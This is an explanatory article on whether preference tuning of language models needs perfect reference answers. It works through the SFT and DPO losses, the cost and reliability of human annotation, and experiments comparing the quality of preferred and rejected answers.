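# Does preference tuning need perfect reference answers? The dispute and the methods that do without them

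## Reference answers, preference pairs and how training uses them

Preference tuning is one of the later stages of training a language model. A developer first trains the model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. The model can then continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. To turn it into an assistant, the developer trains it on a much smaller set of examples. Some of these contain a prompt and a single answer to imitate. Preference tuning uses examples that contain a prompt and two answers, one of them marked as better.

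A reference answer is one that someone supplies as the correct or ideal reply to a prompt. People write some of them and stronger models write others. Good ones are expensive, and for a hard enough task nobody may be able to write one. So it matters whether the better answer in a preference pair has to be correct or only better than the other.

OpenAI used both kinds of example when it turned its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team of 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, which went into a training set of about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked outputs from OpenAI's own models for a set of about 33,000 prompts. Most of these outputs came from a model still in training. To rank them, contractors only had to judge which of several answers was better, without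 writing a good answer themselves.

### One prompt, three answers

Take the prompt "Why does the Moon always show the same face to the Earth?" and three possible replies.

- Good: "The Moon turns on its axis once in the time it takes to go round the Earth, about 29.5 days, so the same side always points towards us. The Earth's tidal pull slowed the Moon's spin long ago until the two periods matched."
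- Mediocre: "The Moon is tidally locked to the Earth."
- Bad: "The Moon does not spin, so we only ever see one side."

The good answer contains an error. The Moon orbits the Earth in about 27.3 days; 29.5 days is the time from one new moon to the next. A knowledgeable person writing from memory could easily make this mistake, and a reviewer could easily miss it.

Suppose a developer uses the good answer for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given answers by raising their probability. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write in essentially this form:

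$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer of $m$ tokens, $y_t$ is its token number $t$, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before that one. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities that the model assigns with those parameters. Papers often call $\pi_\theta$ a "policy", a word from reinforcement learning. The SFT loss, the number that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the same quantity:

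$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Each token of the answer has a term in the sum, and no term depends on whether the token is factually correct. Training therefore raises the probability of "29.5" along with that of "tidal". To prevent this, the developer has to find and correct the error, or leave that part of the answer out of the loss.

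Zeng and colleagues call the response in SFT a "golden answer". They show that minimising the loss over many examples is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of the human writers' answers and the model's. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A model that minimised it perfectly would write as those people do, and would get the length of the Moon's orbit wrong as often as they do. This helps explain why guides to SFT are strict about accuracy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for instance, requires every response to be factually accurate.

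Experiments support this worry, at least for arithmetic. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) planted common types of model error in worked solutions to school mathematics problems and ran SFT on 361 versions of the data. Accuracy fell as the share of corrupted solutions rose. A later round of reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and is rewarded for the successful ones, restored accuracy to near the level reached with clean data, even when every solution had been corrupted. The damage was reversible in a subject where a program can check the final answer, but few prompts have answers that can be checked this way.

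Imitation would have another problem even without the slip. The Moon question has thousands of good answers, but SFT on one raises the probability of only that wording. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) makes this point about open-ended writing, where a single reference answer is "rarely the unique optimum", and gives it as a reason to train on comparisons as well.

### Pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

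A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ ($w$ for "win", $l$ for "lose"; many papers call the preferred answer "chosen"). The three Moon answers give three pairs: good over mediocre, good over bad, and mediocre over bad. The judge that orders them may be a person, a model or a fixed rule. Comparing answers is easier than writing one, but somebody still has to decide what "better" means. A judge can put the three answers in this order without noticing the wrong number of days, but one who cares most about accuracy might notice it and place the mediocre answer first, since that answer contains nothing false.

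To learn from such labels, a method needs some assumption about how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of choice. It gives each answer a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and sets the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

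The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, with $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. Suppose the good, mediocre and bad answers have rewards of 3, 1 and 0. The model then predicts that judges prefer good to mediocre 88% of the time, since $\sigma(3 - 1) \approx 0.88$, and mediocre to bad 73% of the time, since $\sigma(1 - 0) \approx 0.73$.

Subtracting 10 from all three rewards makes them −7, −9 and −10 and leaves both percentages unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states the general result that two reward functions produce the same preferences if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons among a prompt's answers therefore can't show whether those answers are all excellent or all terrible. This is the main formal reason to suspect that preference tuning might not need perfect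 answers.

The model assumes that one set of scores, and therefore one consistent ranking, can represent the judges' preferences. A group of people may not have such a ranking, in which case no set of scores can reproduce their preferences. Zeng and colleagues give the classic example of three people, each with consistent preferences, who together vote two to one for the first answer over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first.

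### The DPO loss

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older way to use preference pairs, the developer first trains a separate reward model on the pairs, then uses reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers with high reward. Rafailov and colleagues' method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

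Like RLHF, DPO aims for high reward without straying far from the model as it stood before preference tuning. Training keeps a frozen copy of that starting model, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and measures change against it, though the copy is assumed to be imperfect. Papers call the copy the "reference policy", which can be confusing because it is unrelated to reference answers, the texts that someone puts forward as ideal. Rafailov and colleagues use "reference" both for the frozen model and for the human-written summaries against which they test their results.

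The best trade-off between reward and closeness to the starting model has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal model $\pi^*$ multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. The positive number $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the starting model, with smaller values permitting larger changes. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for one summarisation task. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Computing it would require summing over every possible answer, which is infeasible.

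It turns out that nobody has to. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\bigl(\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that a computer can read off the two models. Replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and taking the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed label gives the DPO loss for one pair:

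$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(u), \qquad u = \beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)$$

Here $\Delta_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$ measures how far the preferred answer's log-probability has moved since training began, and $\Delta_l$ is the same quantity for the rejected answer $y_l$. The margin $u$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the two. Training minimises the average loss over all pairs.

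A worked case with $\beta = 0.1$ makes this concrete. Before training, neither answer has moved, so $u = 0$ and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.693$. Suppose that after some training the preferred answer's log-probability has risen by 2, which makes the answer about seven times as likely as before, and the rejected answer's has fallen by 3, which makes it about one-twentieth as likely. Then

$$u = 0.1 \times 2 - 0.1 \times (-3) = 0.5, \qquad \sigma(0.5) \approx 0.622, \qquad -\log 0.622 \approx 0.474$$

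Suppose instead that both answers have become less likely, with changes of −3 for the preferred answer and −8 for the rejected one. The margin is $0.1 \times (-3) - 0.1 \times (-8) = 0.5$ and the loss is again 0.474, because it depends only on the difference between the two changes. The preferred answer became seven times as likely in the previous example but lost 95% of its probability in this one. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that DPO often lowers the probability of both answers, an effect known as likelihood displacement. Methods such as *SLIME* (2026) add a separate term to maintain the preferred answer's probability.

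### What one training step changes

The gradient of the loss shows which way a step of training moves the model:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-u)\, \bigl(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\bigr)$$

The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the direction of parameter change that increases a quantity fastest. Training steps against the gradient of the loss, so the bracket pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The upward push is the same one SFT applies.

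The factor $\sigma(-u)$ sets the strength of both pushes. It is 0.5 at the start and about 0.38 in the worked case. If the model ranks the pair the wrong way round, with $u = -2$, it is 0.88. At $u = 5$ it is below 0.01, and the pair contributes almost nothing. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) concludes that pairs with a very wide quality gap give little further signal once the margin reflects that gap. The weighting also keeps training stable. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a method on summaries that raised one answer's probability and lowered the other's without this weight, the model produced long strings of the word "when".

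In the pair of good over bad, the 29.5 days slip occurs only in the preferred answer, so DPO raises its probability much as SFT would. Preference tuning therefore gives no general protection against errors in preferred answers. But if both answers open with the same sentence containing the slip, word for word, and differ only afterwards, each token of that sentence has the same probability in both. Their terms in the bracket cancel, and DPO does not directly push the slip's probability up or down. SFT, which uses no rejected answer, would still reinforce the slip. How much harm a flaw does under DPO thus depends on whether the rejected answer shares it.

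A model may also be trained by imitation before DPO begins. Rafailov and colleagues recommend starting from an SFT model, and where none was available they made one by running SFT on the preferred answers. This trains the model to imitate any mistakes in those answers.

### Three requirements

People who say that preference tuning needs "good" preferred answers may mean any of three things:

1. The preferred answer must be flawless.
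2. It must be better than what the starting model would have written.
3. It must be better than the rejected answer.

Suppose the starting model gives the mediocre Moon answer. In the good-over-bad pair, the preferred answer is flawed but better than both the rejected answer and the starting model's. The mediocre-over-bad pair is weak because its preferred answer beats the rejected one but is no better than what the starting model can already produce. A flawless preferred answer doesn't guarantee a quality gap, because the rejected answer may be flawless too, and a judge can then choose between them only by taste or by chance.

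The dispute is over whether the preferred answer must be perfect, must be better than what the starting model would write, or need only be better than the rejected answer. The loss depends on which answer is labelled as better, so it assumes that the label is right, but it doesn't measure whether the preferred answer is perfect or better than the starting model's own. The form of the loss doesn't settle the dispute, because two pairs can have the same loss and still push the model towards very different text. Experiments are needed to find out what the model then writes on new prompts.

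Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the quality of the preferred answers dominates the outcome and that the quality of the rejected ones matters much less. They base this partly on the form of the policy that minimises the DPO loss. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that high absolute quality is "not strictly necessary" and that pairs of weak answers can improve a model that SFT on the same preferred answers would make worse. They claim only that such pairs exist, not that any pair will work, and they add that the preferred answer should not be much worse than the starting model's own. Neither group requires flawless answers, but they disagree about how much the preferred answer's own quality matters once it is better than the rejected one.

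## Why flawless reference answers are hard to produce

Neither side of the dispute asks for flawless preferred answers, partly because hardly anyone can supply them. Good answers take a lot of skilled labour, and writers can't put into an answer what they don't know. Reviewers miss errors, so nobody can be sure that an answer is flawless even when it is. Models also improve, so the best answer from one year may be worse than what a model produces unaided the next. More money can pay for the labour but does very little about this last problem.

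### The cost of writing and the cost of judging

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an early OpenAI paper, used comparisons to train models that summarise Reddit posts. The comparisons took thousands of hours of labellers' time, and the team couldn't afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality written summaries as a baseline. So the paper, which did much to establish training on comparisons, couldn't show whether the same effort spent on writing summaries would have worked as well.

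InstructGPT, two years later, doesn't settle this either. Ouyang and colleagues report that labellers preferred its outputs to those of a baseline trained only on written demonstrations about 73% of the time. But InstructGPT learned from demonstrations before it learned from comparisons, so the result shows that comparisons add something to written answers, but not whether they could replace them.

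Meta relied even more on people judging answers rather than writing them. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a training set of 27,540 written answers and more than a million comparisons. Meta stopped commissioning written answers after finding that the model's own were often about as good, and had the annotators compare answers instead.

None of these older reports measured both how long people take to write an answer and how long they take to judge one on the same prompts, but two papers from 2024 give times for judging. Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics*, had professional linguists score machine translations from 0 to 100. A thousand scores took 10 to 11 hours, or a little under 40 seconds each. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, asked contractors at OpenAI to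 list everything wrong with a piece of model-written code, and the median contractor took around fifty minutes per example.

Code is harder to read than a translated sentence, so the two times aren't directly comparable. But the tasks also differ, because a judge needs to find only one difference that matters to rank one answer above another, while a reviewer has to check an entire answer to certify it as flawless.

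### What the writer knows

Touvron and colleagues make the usual argument that a model trained to imitate annotators can't exceed the writing ability of the best ones. Even good annotators write very differently from one another, and the model learns their poor answers along with the good ones. The team thinks people differ less when they compare two answers than when they write one. It had managed a great deal of annotation, but it offers no controlled experiment to support these views.

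McAleese and colleagues studied how well OpenAI's contractors could review code in which other contractors had planted bugs. The reviewers came from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline a task, but they caught far fewer of the bugs than OpenAI's models did. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. The study measured reviewing rather than writing, but someone who doesn't know a library can't write a flawless answer that uses it.

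Many prompts have no well-defined flawless answer. Ouyang and colleagues sorted the prompts that OpenAI's customers had sent and found that 45.6% were requests to generate text, such as a short story, and another 11.2% were requests to brainstorm. A story can contain no mistakes and still be dull to readers. More expertise on the writer's part doesn't solve this, because readers disagree about what they want.

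### Whether anyone can tell

Specialists make mistakes, and the colleagues who check their work miss some of them. Mathematicians wrote FrontierMath, a collection of very hard math problems that the research institute Epoch AI uses to test models. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. FrontierMath is a test set, not training data, and some of the errors may have been in the questions rather than the answers. But a test with wrong answers is of little use, so its makers had good reason to be careful. A developer who needs tens of thousands of training answers is unlikely to take more care over each one.

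McAleese and colleagues trained a model, CriticGPT, to point out faults in answers, and ran it on a large part of the ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these tasks had nothing to do with code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique at hand, and in 24% of those cases agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

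The 24% is a share of only the answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of all "flawless" answers were bad. The 6% comes from a second look at "flawless" answers in general. CriticGPT's critiques also include invented faults, which McAleese and colleagues acknowledge can mislead readers. The audit does establish that a "flawless" rating means one person noticed nothing wrong. A second person working the same way sometimes notices a fault, and a person with a list of suspected faults can find more.

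The same difficulty limits judging. Judging is usually easier than writing, but McAleese and colleagues expect this advantage to run out as models improve, and conclude that typical people already can't evaluate model output consistently without help. Someone comparing two answers can still pick the better one after missing an error, as in the Moon example, but a reviewer who misses an error in a reference answer has approved something false.

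### Harmful and mislabelled preferred answers

Annotators who compare answers don't have to write them, but they can only choose from the answers they are given. In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) examined how this affects the preferred answers in two public dialogue datasets. HH ("helpful and harmless") comes from the AI company Anthropic. PKU-SafeRLHF comes from Peking University, and its annotators also marked each answer as safe or unsafe. Duan and colleagues call a preferred answer noisy if it is toxic or more harmful than the rejected answer it is paired with.

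The safety marks allow a simple count. Duan and colleagues set it beside the corresponding figures for the data that Meta used to make Llama 2 safer:

| Data | Only the preferred answer is safe | Both answers are safe | Both answers are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 37.24% | 15.68% | 47.08% |
| Llama 2 safety data | 18% | 47% | 35% |

In almost half of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, neither answer is safe, so even a perfect annotator would have to prefer a harmful one. The remedy is either better candidate answers or a method that can use pairs of bad ones.

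Duan and colleagues also ran an automatic toxicity classifier over the preferred answers. It flagged 33.88% in one dataset and 8.03% in the other, but the paper is inconsistent about which is which. A table gives the higher figure for HH, but a later appendix gives it for PKU-SafeRLHF. The appendix fits the other numbers better. The classifier flagged 40.71% of all answers in PKU-SafeRLHF, so if it had flagged only 8% of the preferred ones, it would have flagged about 73% of the rejected ones. Yet it flagged only 46.65% of the answers annotators had marked unsafe.

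That last figure is also a reason not to rely on the classifier, which passed more than half of the answers that people considered unsafe. Perspective, another automatic tool, flagged only 4.04% of preferred answers in HH and 1.58% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Duan and colleagues explain that Perspective detects openly toxic language and tends to miss calm advice on how to do something unethical. The share of harmful preferred answers is clearly not negligible, but these tools can't measure it to within a factor of several.

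Mislabelled pairs are even harder to count. When Duan and colleagues had two OpenAI models pick the better answer in each HH pair, GPT-3.5 chose the annotators' preferred answer 54% of the time and GPT-4 only 34% of the time. On PKU-SafeRLHF the figures were 56% and 48%. Some of the labels are surely wrong, but the two models' agreement rates on HH differ by 20 percentage points, so at most one of them can be a good measure of the error rate, and perhaps neither is.

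The audit doesn't tell us how good written reference answers are, because nobody offered any of these preferred answers as ideal. It does show that the label "preferred" guarantees very little about an answer's quality. This matters in DPO because the loss favours the preferred answer over the rejected one whether or not the preferred one is harmful.

### When the model is better than the reference

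Translation is a good field for finding references that models have overtaken, because it has large collections that pair each sentence with a human translation. In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) audited FLORES-200, one of the most carefully made of these collections. They had GPT-4 and a much smaller specialised model, ALMA-13B-LoRA, translate 2,009 sentences in each direction between English and German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian.

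Xu and colleagues then scored the systems' translations and the human references with two models, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET. Older metrics measure how closely a translation resembles a reference, so the reference always gets the highest score. KIWI-XXL and XCOMET are reference-free metrics that estimate quality from the source sentence and the translation alone, so a system's translation can outscore the reference. The table gives the share of sentences on which each system did so, averaged over the five languages.

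| Direction | System | By KIWI-XXL | By XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into English | ALMA-13B-LoRA | 73.24% | 60.17% |
| Into English | GPT-4 | 79.43% | 54.25% |
| Out of English | ALMA-13B-LoRA | 42.15% | 35.46% |
| Out of English | GPT-4 | 49.13% | 38.09% |

The human references score very poorly in the results into English, but this may partly reflect how FLORES-200 was made. Professional translators took English sentences from Wikimedia sites and translated them into the other languages. So in the direction into English, the "reference" is the original sentence and the "source" is a translation of it. If that translation strayed from the original, a scorer will mark the original down for not matching it.

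This seems to have happened in Xu and colleagues' example of a flawed reference. The English reference reads "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", where CEP is Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council. Xu and colleagues fault it for leaving out the council's full name, which both systems supply. Michel Martelly was Haiti's president, and the sentence is about the fifth council of his presidency. In the Chinese version, he is selected for the council for the fifth time, and GPT-4 translated this mistake faithfully. The English sentence is a poor target for a model learning to translate the Chinese one, so Xu and colleagues have a point about training data, but their example doesn't show a machine translating better than a person.

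For translation out of English, where the references really are professional translations, the systems outscored them on between 35% and 49% of sentences. This is the fairer test of human translators, and the references score higher on average. But if the scores are accurate, a developer who used every reference as an ideal answer would often be training GPT-4 to translate worse than it already does. Xu and colleagues also scored the test sets of WMT, an annual translation competition, where the references are translations in both directions. On KIWI-XXL, GPT-4 averaged 82.60 into English, against 80.10 for the references, and 83.83 out of English, against 83.47. So the advantage into English doesn't depend entirely on the peculiarity of FLORES-200.

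All of this depends on the scorers, and Agrawal and colleagues give good reason to doubt them on individual sentences. Their linguists scored five systems' translations of 200 sentences from English to German and 200 from Chinese to English. The rank correlation between the linguists' scores and those of KIWI-XXL and the largest XCOMET model was between 0.24 and 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Each scorer's top choice was among the linguist's favourites 44% to 47% of the time. Based on how often the linguists gave several translations the top score, a random pick would have been among the favourites about 26% of the time for German and 39% for Chinese, so the scorers did only slightly better than chance for Chinese.

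Part of the disagreement may come from personal taste, since only one linguist worked on each language pair, and part from the difficulty of ranking translations that were all fairly good. But Xu and colleagues faced the same difficulty, because they were also comparing good translations. A higher score for the machine's version doesn't prove that a bilingual reader would prefer it to the human one, and the scorers may share biases with the systems they rate, such as a preference for literal renderings. People in the study compared translations from Xu and colleagues' own model before and after it was trained with a method based on the audit, but none of them compared a system's translations with human references.

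Human labellers in Stiennon and colleagues' study also preferred the trained model's summaries to the human-written references, although Reddit users had written these for their own posts and weren't trying to produce ideal summaries. *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a stronger case because it asked physicians to write ideal answers to health questions. Physicians who could see answers from OpenAI's September 2024 models improved on them, but those who saw answers from the April 2025 models did not. A model graded the answers using criteria that physicians had written. Models have improved a great deal since, so this obstacle has probably grown faster than any of the others.

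### Would a small number of very good answers do?

The difficulty of writing flawless reference answers may matter less than it seems, because a developer may need only a few. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran SFT on a model with 65 billion parameters, using only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers and no preference tuning. People judged its answers to be as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model learns almost everything it knows before SFT, and that the examples mainly teach it the style and format of answers. Touvron and colleagues came to a similar view at Meta, where a few tens of thousands of good written answers worked better than a much larger number of mediocre ones.

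Later work extended the idea to reasoning. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 1,000 difficult questions with worked reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models, and got strong results in competition mathematics.

Labour is much less of an obstacle when the set of reference answers is small. If checking an answer properly takes fifty minutes, as it did for OpenAI's code reviewers, a thousand answers take about 830 hours, or five months of one person's working time. Checking one answer for each of the 33,000 prompts in InstructGPT's comparison data would take more than 27,000 hours. Zhou and colleagues nonetheless warn that writing such examples takes much mental effort and is hard to scale up.

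It also helps with checking, since several people can review each answer, though they will only catch errors that at least one of them can recognise. It partly overcomes limits of skill too, because a developer can pick the best writers and let them stick to what they know. This works well for teaching a manner of answering, but helps much less with a task that no available writer can do.

Models can still overtake their references when the reference set is small. A small set may be cheaper to replace when it goes out of date, but someone still has to write the better answers. *s1* avoids the need for human writers by taking answers from a stronger model, which doesn't help a developer whose model is already the strongest at the task.

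LIMA's answers were not flawless either. Three-quarters of them came from online forums and wikiHow, a site of how-to articles, and Zhou and colleagues selected them for quality and style without certifying that every statement was true. Their result is evidence that a modest number of good answers can be enough to turn a capable model into a useful assistant, but not that those answers must be perfect.

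## The view that the preferred answer must be good

A developer with money to improve a set of preference pairs can widen the quality gap between the answers in each pair by buying better preferred answers or finding worse rejected ones. Pan and colleagues favour buying better preferred answers, and argue that a wider gap helps mainly because it usually means the preferred answers are better. They offer a theory of what DPO can learn from a set of pairs, and experiments that vary the preferred and rejected answers separately. The "best" answers in their data were only the highest-scoring of the five available.

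### Good answers that never appear in the data

If the training pairs for the Moon question contain only the mediocre answer and the bad one, the DPO loss compares those two and doesn't include the good answer. Pan and colleagues prove that a training step leaves the probability of a high-reward answer unchanged if that answer never occurs in the data. A developer who wants excellent answers from a model should therefore include excellent answers in the training data.

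Training makes an answer that does occur in the data more likely if judges prefer it to the answers it is compared with more often than the current model's implied rewards predict. It makes the answer less likely if judges prefer it less often than predicted. For example, if judges prefer an answer 88% of the time, training makes it more likely when the model predicts 70% and less likely when the model predicts 95%, however good the answer is.

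The proof simplifies a great deal. It assumes that training can change the log-probability of each possible answer independently, whereas a real model computes all of them from the same parameters. It leaves out the normalization that makes the probabilities sum to 1, and it averages over the whole population of pairs rather than a finite dataset. It also drops terms in the square of the learning rate, which is harmless because the rate is around $10^{-5}$.

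The serious problem for the theorem is that a model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Taken literally, the theorem would mean that DPO doesn't change a model's answers to prompts outside the training set, but DPO does improve answers to new prompts.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a closely related theorem and compare it with the behaviour of a real language model. (Two of the four authors also worked on Pan and colleagues' paper, so the two papers aren't independent.) One training step on a single pair made the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and hardly changed the probability of unrelated answers. It also made an answer close in meaning to the preferred one noticeably more likely. After a step on a whole dataset of pairs, many preferred answers became less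 likely. The researchers attribute this likelihood displacement partly to the fact that training on one answer also changes the probability of answers with similar meanings.

A weaker claim still holds, which is that tuning affects an answer absent from the data only indirectly, through similar answers that are present. For the Moon question, that indirect effect may be enough, since the good answer and the mediocre one describe the same fact. It is less likely to be enough for a difficult proof when nothing in the data is close to a correct one.

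Kim and colleagues also point out that the DPO loss depends on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, not on how large they are. Suppose one model gives the mediocre answer a probability of 0.4 and the bad answer 0.1, while another gives them 0.04 and 0.01. Both models have the same loss on that pair. The second model has a probability of 0.95 left for other answers, and the loss is the same whether those are excellent or gibberish. In practice, training starts from a sensible model and doesn't move it very far, so gibberish is unlikely, but the loss doesn't favour excellent answers.

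Sampling answers from a model doesn't guarantee a good preferred answer. *Instruction Quality Matters* attributes part of the problem to the prompts. It finds that the model rarely answers a poor prompt well, so even the best of several samples may be mediocre.

### Where training would end

The other half of the theory concerns the model DPO would produce if training reached the minimum of the loss. Here $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ is the distribution of preferred answers to a prompt, $\pi_l(y \mid x)$ is the distribution of rejected ones, and we assume that the two answers in a pair are independent draws. Pan and colleagues find the minimum by setting a functional derivative to zero, but there is a shorter derivation of the same result.

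Take any two answers $a$ and $b$. They form a pair with $a$ preferred with probability $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and a pair with $b$ preferred with probability $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. The loss on these pairs is the usual loss for predicting a biased coin, and it is smallest when the predicted probability matches the actual frequency:

$$\sigma(u_{ab}) = \frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b) + \pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)}$$

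Here $u_{ab}$ is the DPO margin for $a$ over $b$. Undoing the sigmoid gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} = \log \frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)} - \log \frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}$$

Each side is some function of $a$ minus the same function of $b$. All such equations therefore hold at once if $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ plus a constant, which means that

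$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left( \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/\beta}$$

The ideal DPO model thus multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that depends on how much more often the answer is preferred than rejected. The derivation doesn't use the Bradley–Terry model, so it holds even when no consistent set of rewards explains the labels.

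The formula assumes that the two answers are independent, which they aren't when a judge has picked the better of two candidates. It also assumes a model flexible enough to represent any distribution. In a real dataset, most answers occur only once, as either the preferred or the rejected answer, so the observed ratio is either zero or infinite. The formula indicates the direction in which training moves the model, but it poorly describes where a short training run stops.

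Pan and colleagues stress one special case. If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected answers come from the starting model, then $\pi_l = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, the two cancel, and

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) = \pi_w(y \mid x)$$

On this view, the trained model would write exactly like the source of the preferred answers, mistakes included. Proponents conclude that the quality of those answers fundamentally limits DPO, and that it would be unreasonable to expect a model to write much better than them.

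That last step is an intuition rather than a theorem. The paper's experiments use $\beta = 0.1$, which makes the exponent 10, and the formula then no longer returns the preferred distribution. It concentrates on the answers whose probability is highest under the preferred distribution relative to the rejected one, and these may be better or worse than a typical preferred answer.

Pan and colleagues also base their view of rejected answers on this formula. If the preferred and rejected answers have identical distributions, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the model learns nothing, so some contrast is necessary. But they argue that if two sets of rejected answers differ only in the kind of nonsense they contain, and the preferred answers contain hardly any nonsense, the ratio can be much the same for both sets over the answers that matter. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because the ratio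 of two very small probabilities can take any value.

### Changing one side of the pair at a time

Pan and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that the Allen Institute for AI had already trained with SFT. They took 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2 and 41,633 from UltraFeedback, both public datasets, and collected five answers to each. They scored the answers with a reward model and used the scores to sort them into best, high, medium, low and worst. Every result is the average of three runs.

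The table gives scores on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares the trained model's answers with those of a fixed competitor. The score is how often the trained model wins, corrected for answer length. The starting model scored 12.7.

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Trained on Open Assistant 2 | Trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
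| Best | Low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |

When the best answers are always preferred, changing the rejected answers moves the score by at most 1.7 points on one dataset and 2.9 on the other. When the worst answers are always rejected, changing the preferred answers moves it by 5.7 and 10.7. Unequal steps between tiers don't explain the difference. On UltraFeedback, going from low to best preferred answers raises their average reward-model score by 4.0, while going from high to worst rejected answers lowers theirs by 5.3. Per point of answer quality, changing the preferred answers has about five times as much effect as changing the rejected ones.

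Pan and colleagues somewhat overstate how consistent the pattern is. They report that scores on every benchmark rise as the preferred answers improve, but on UltraFeedback the score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, first drops from 76.5 to 75.8. They also report no steady trend when only the rejected answers change, though on UltraFeedback the scores on AlpacaEval 2, IFEval and the general-knowledge test MMLU all fall slightly at each step as the rejected answers get better.

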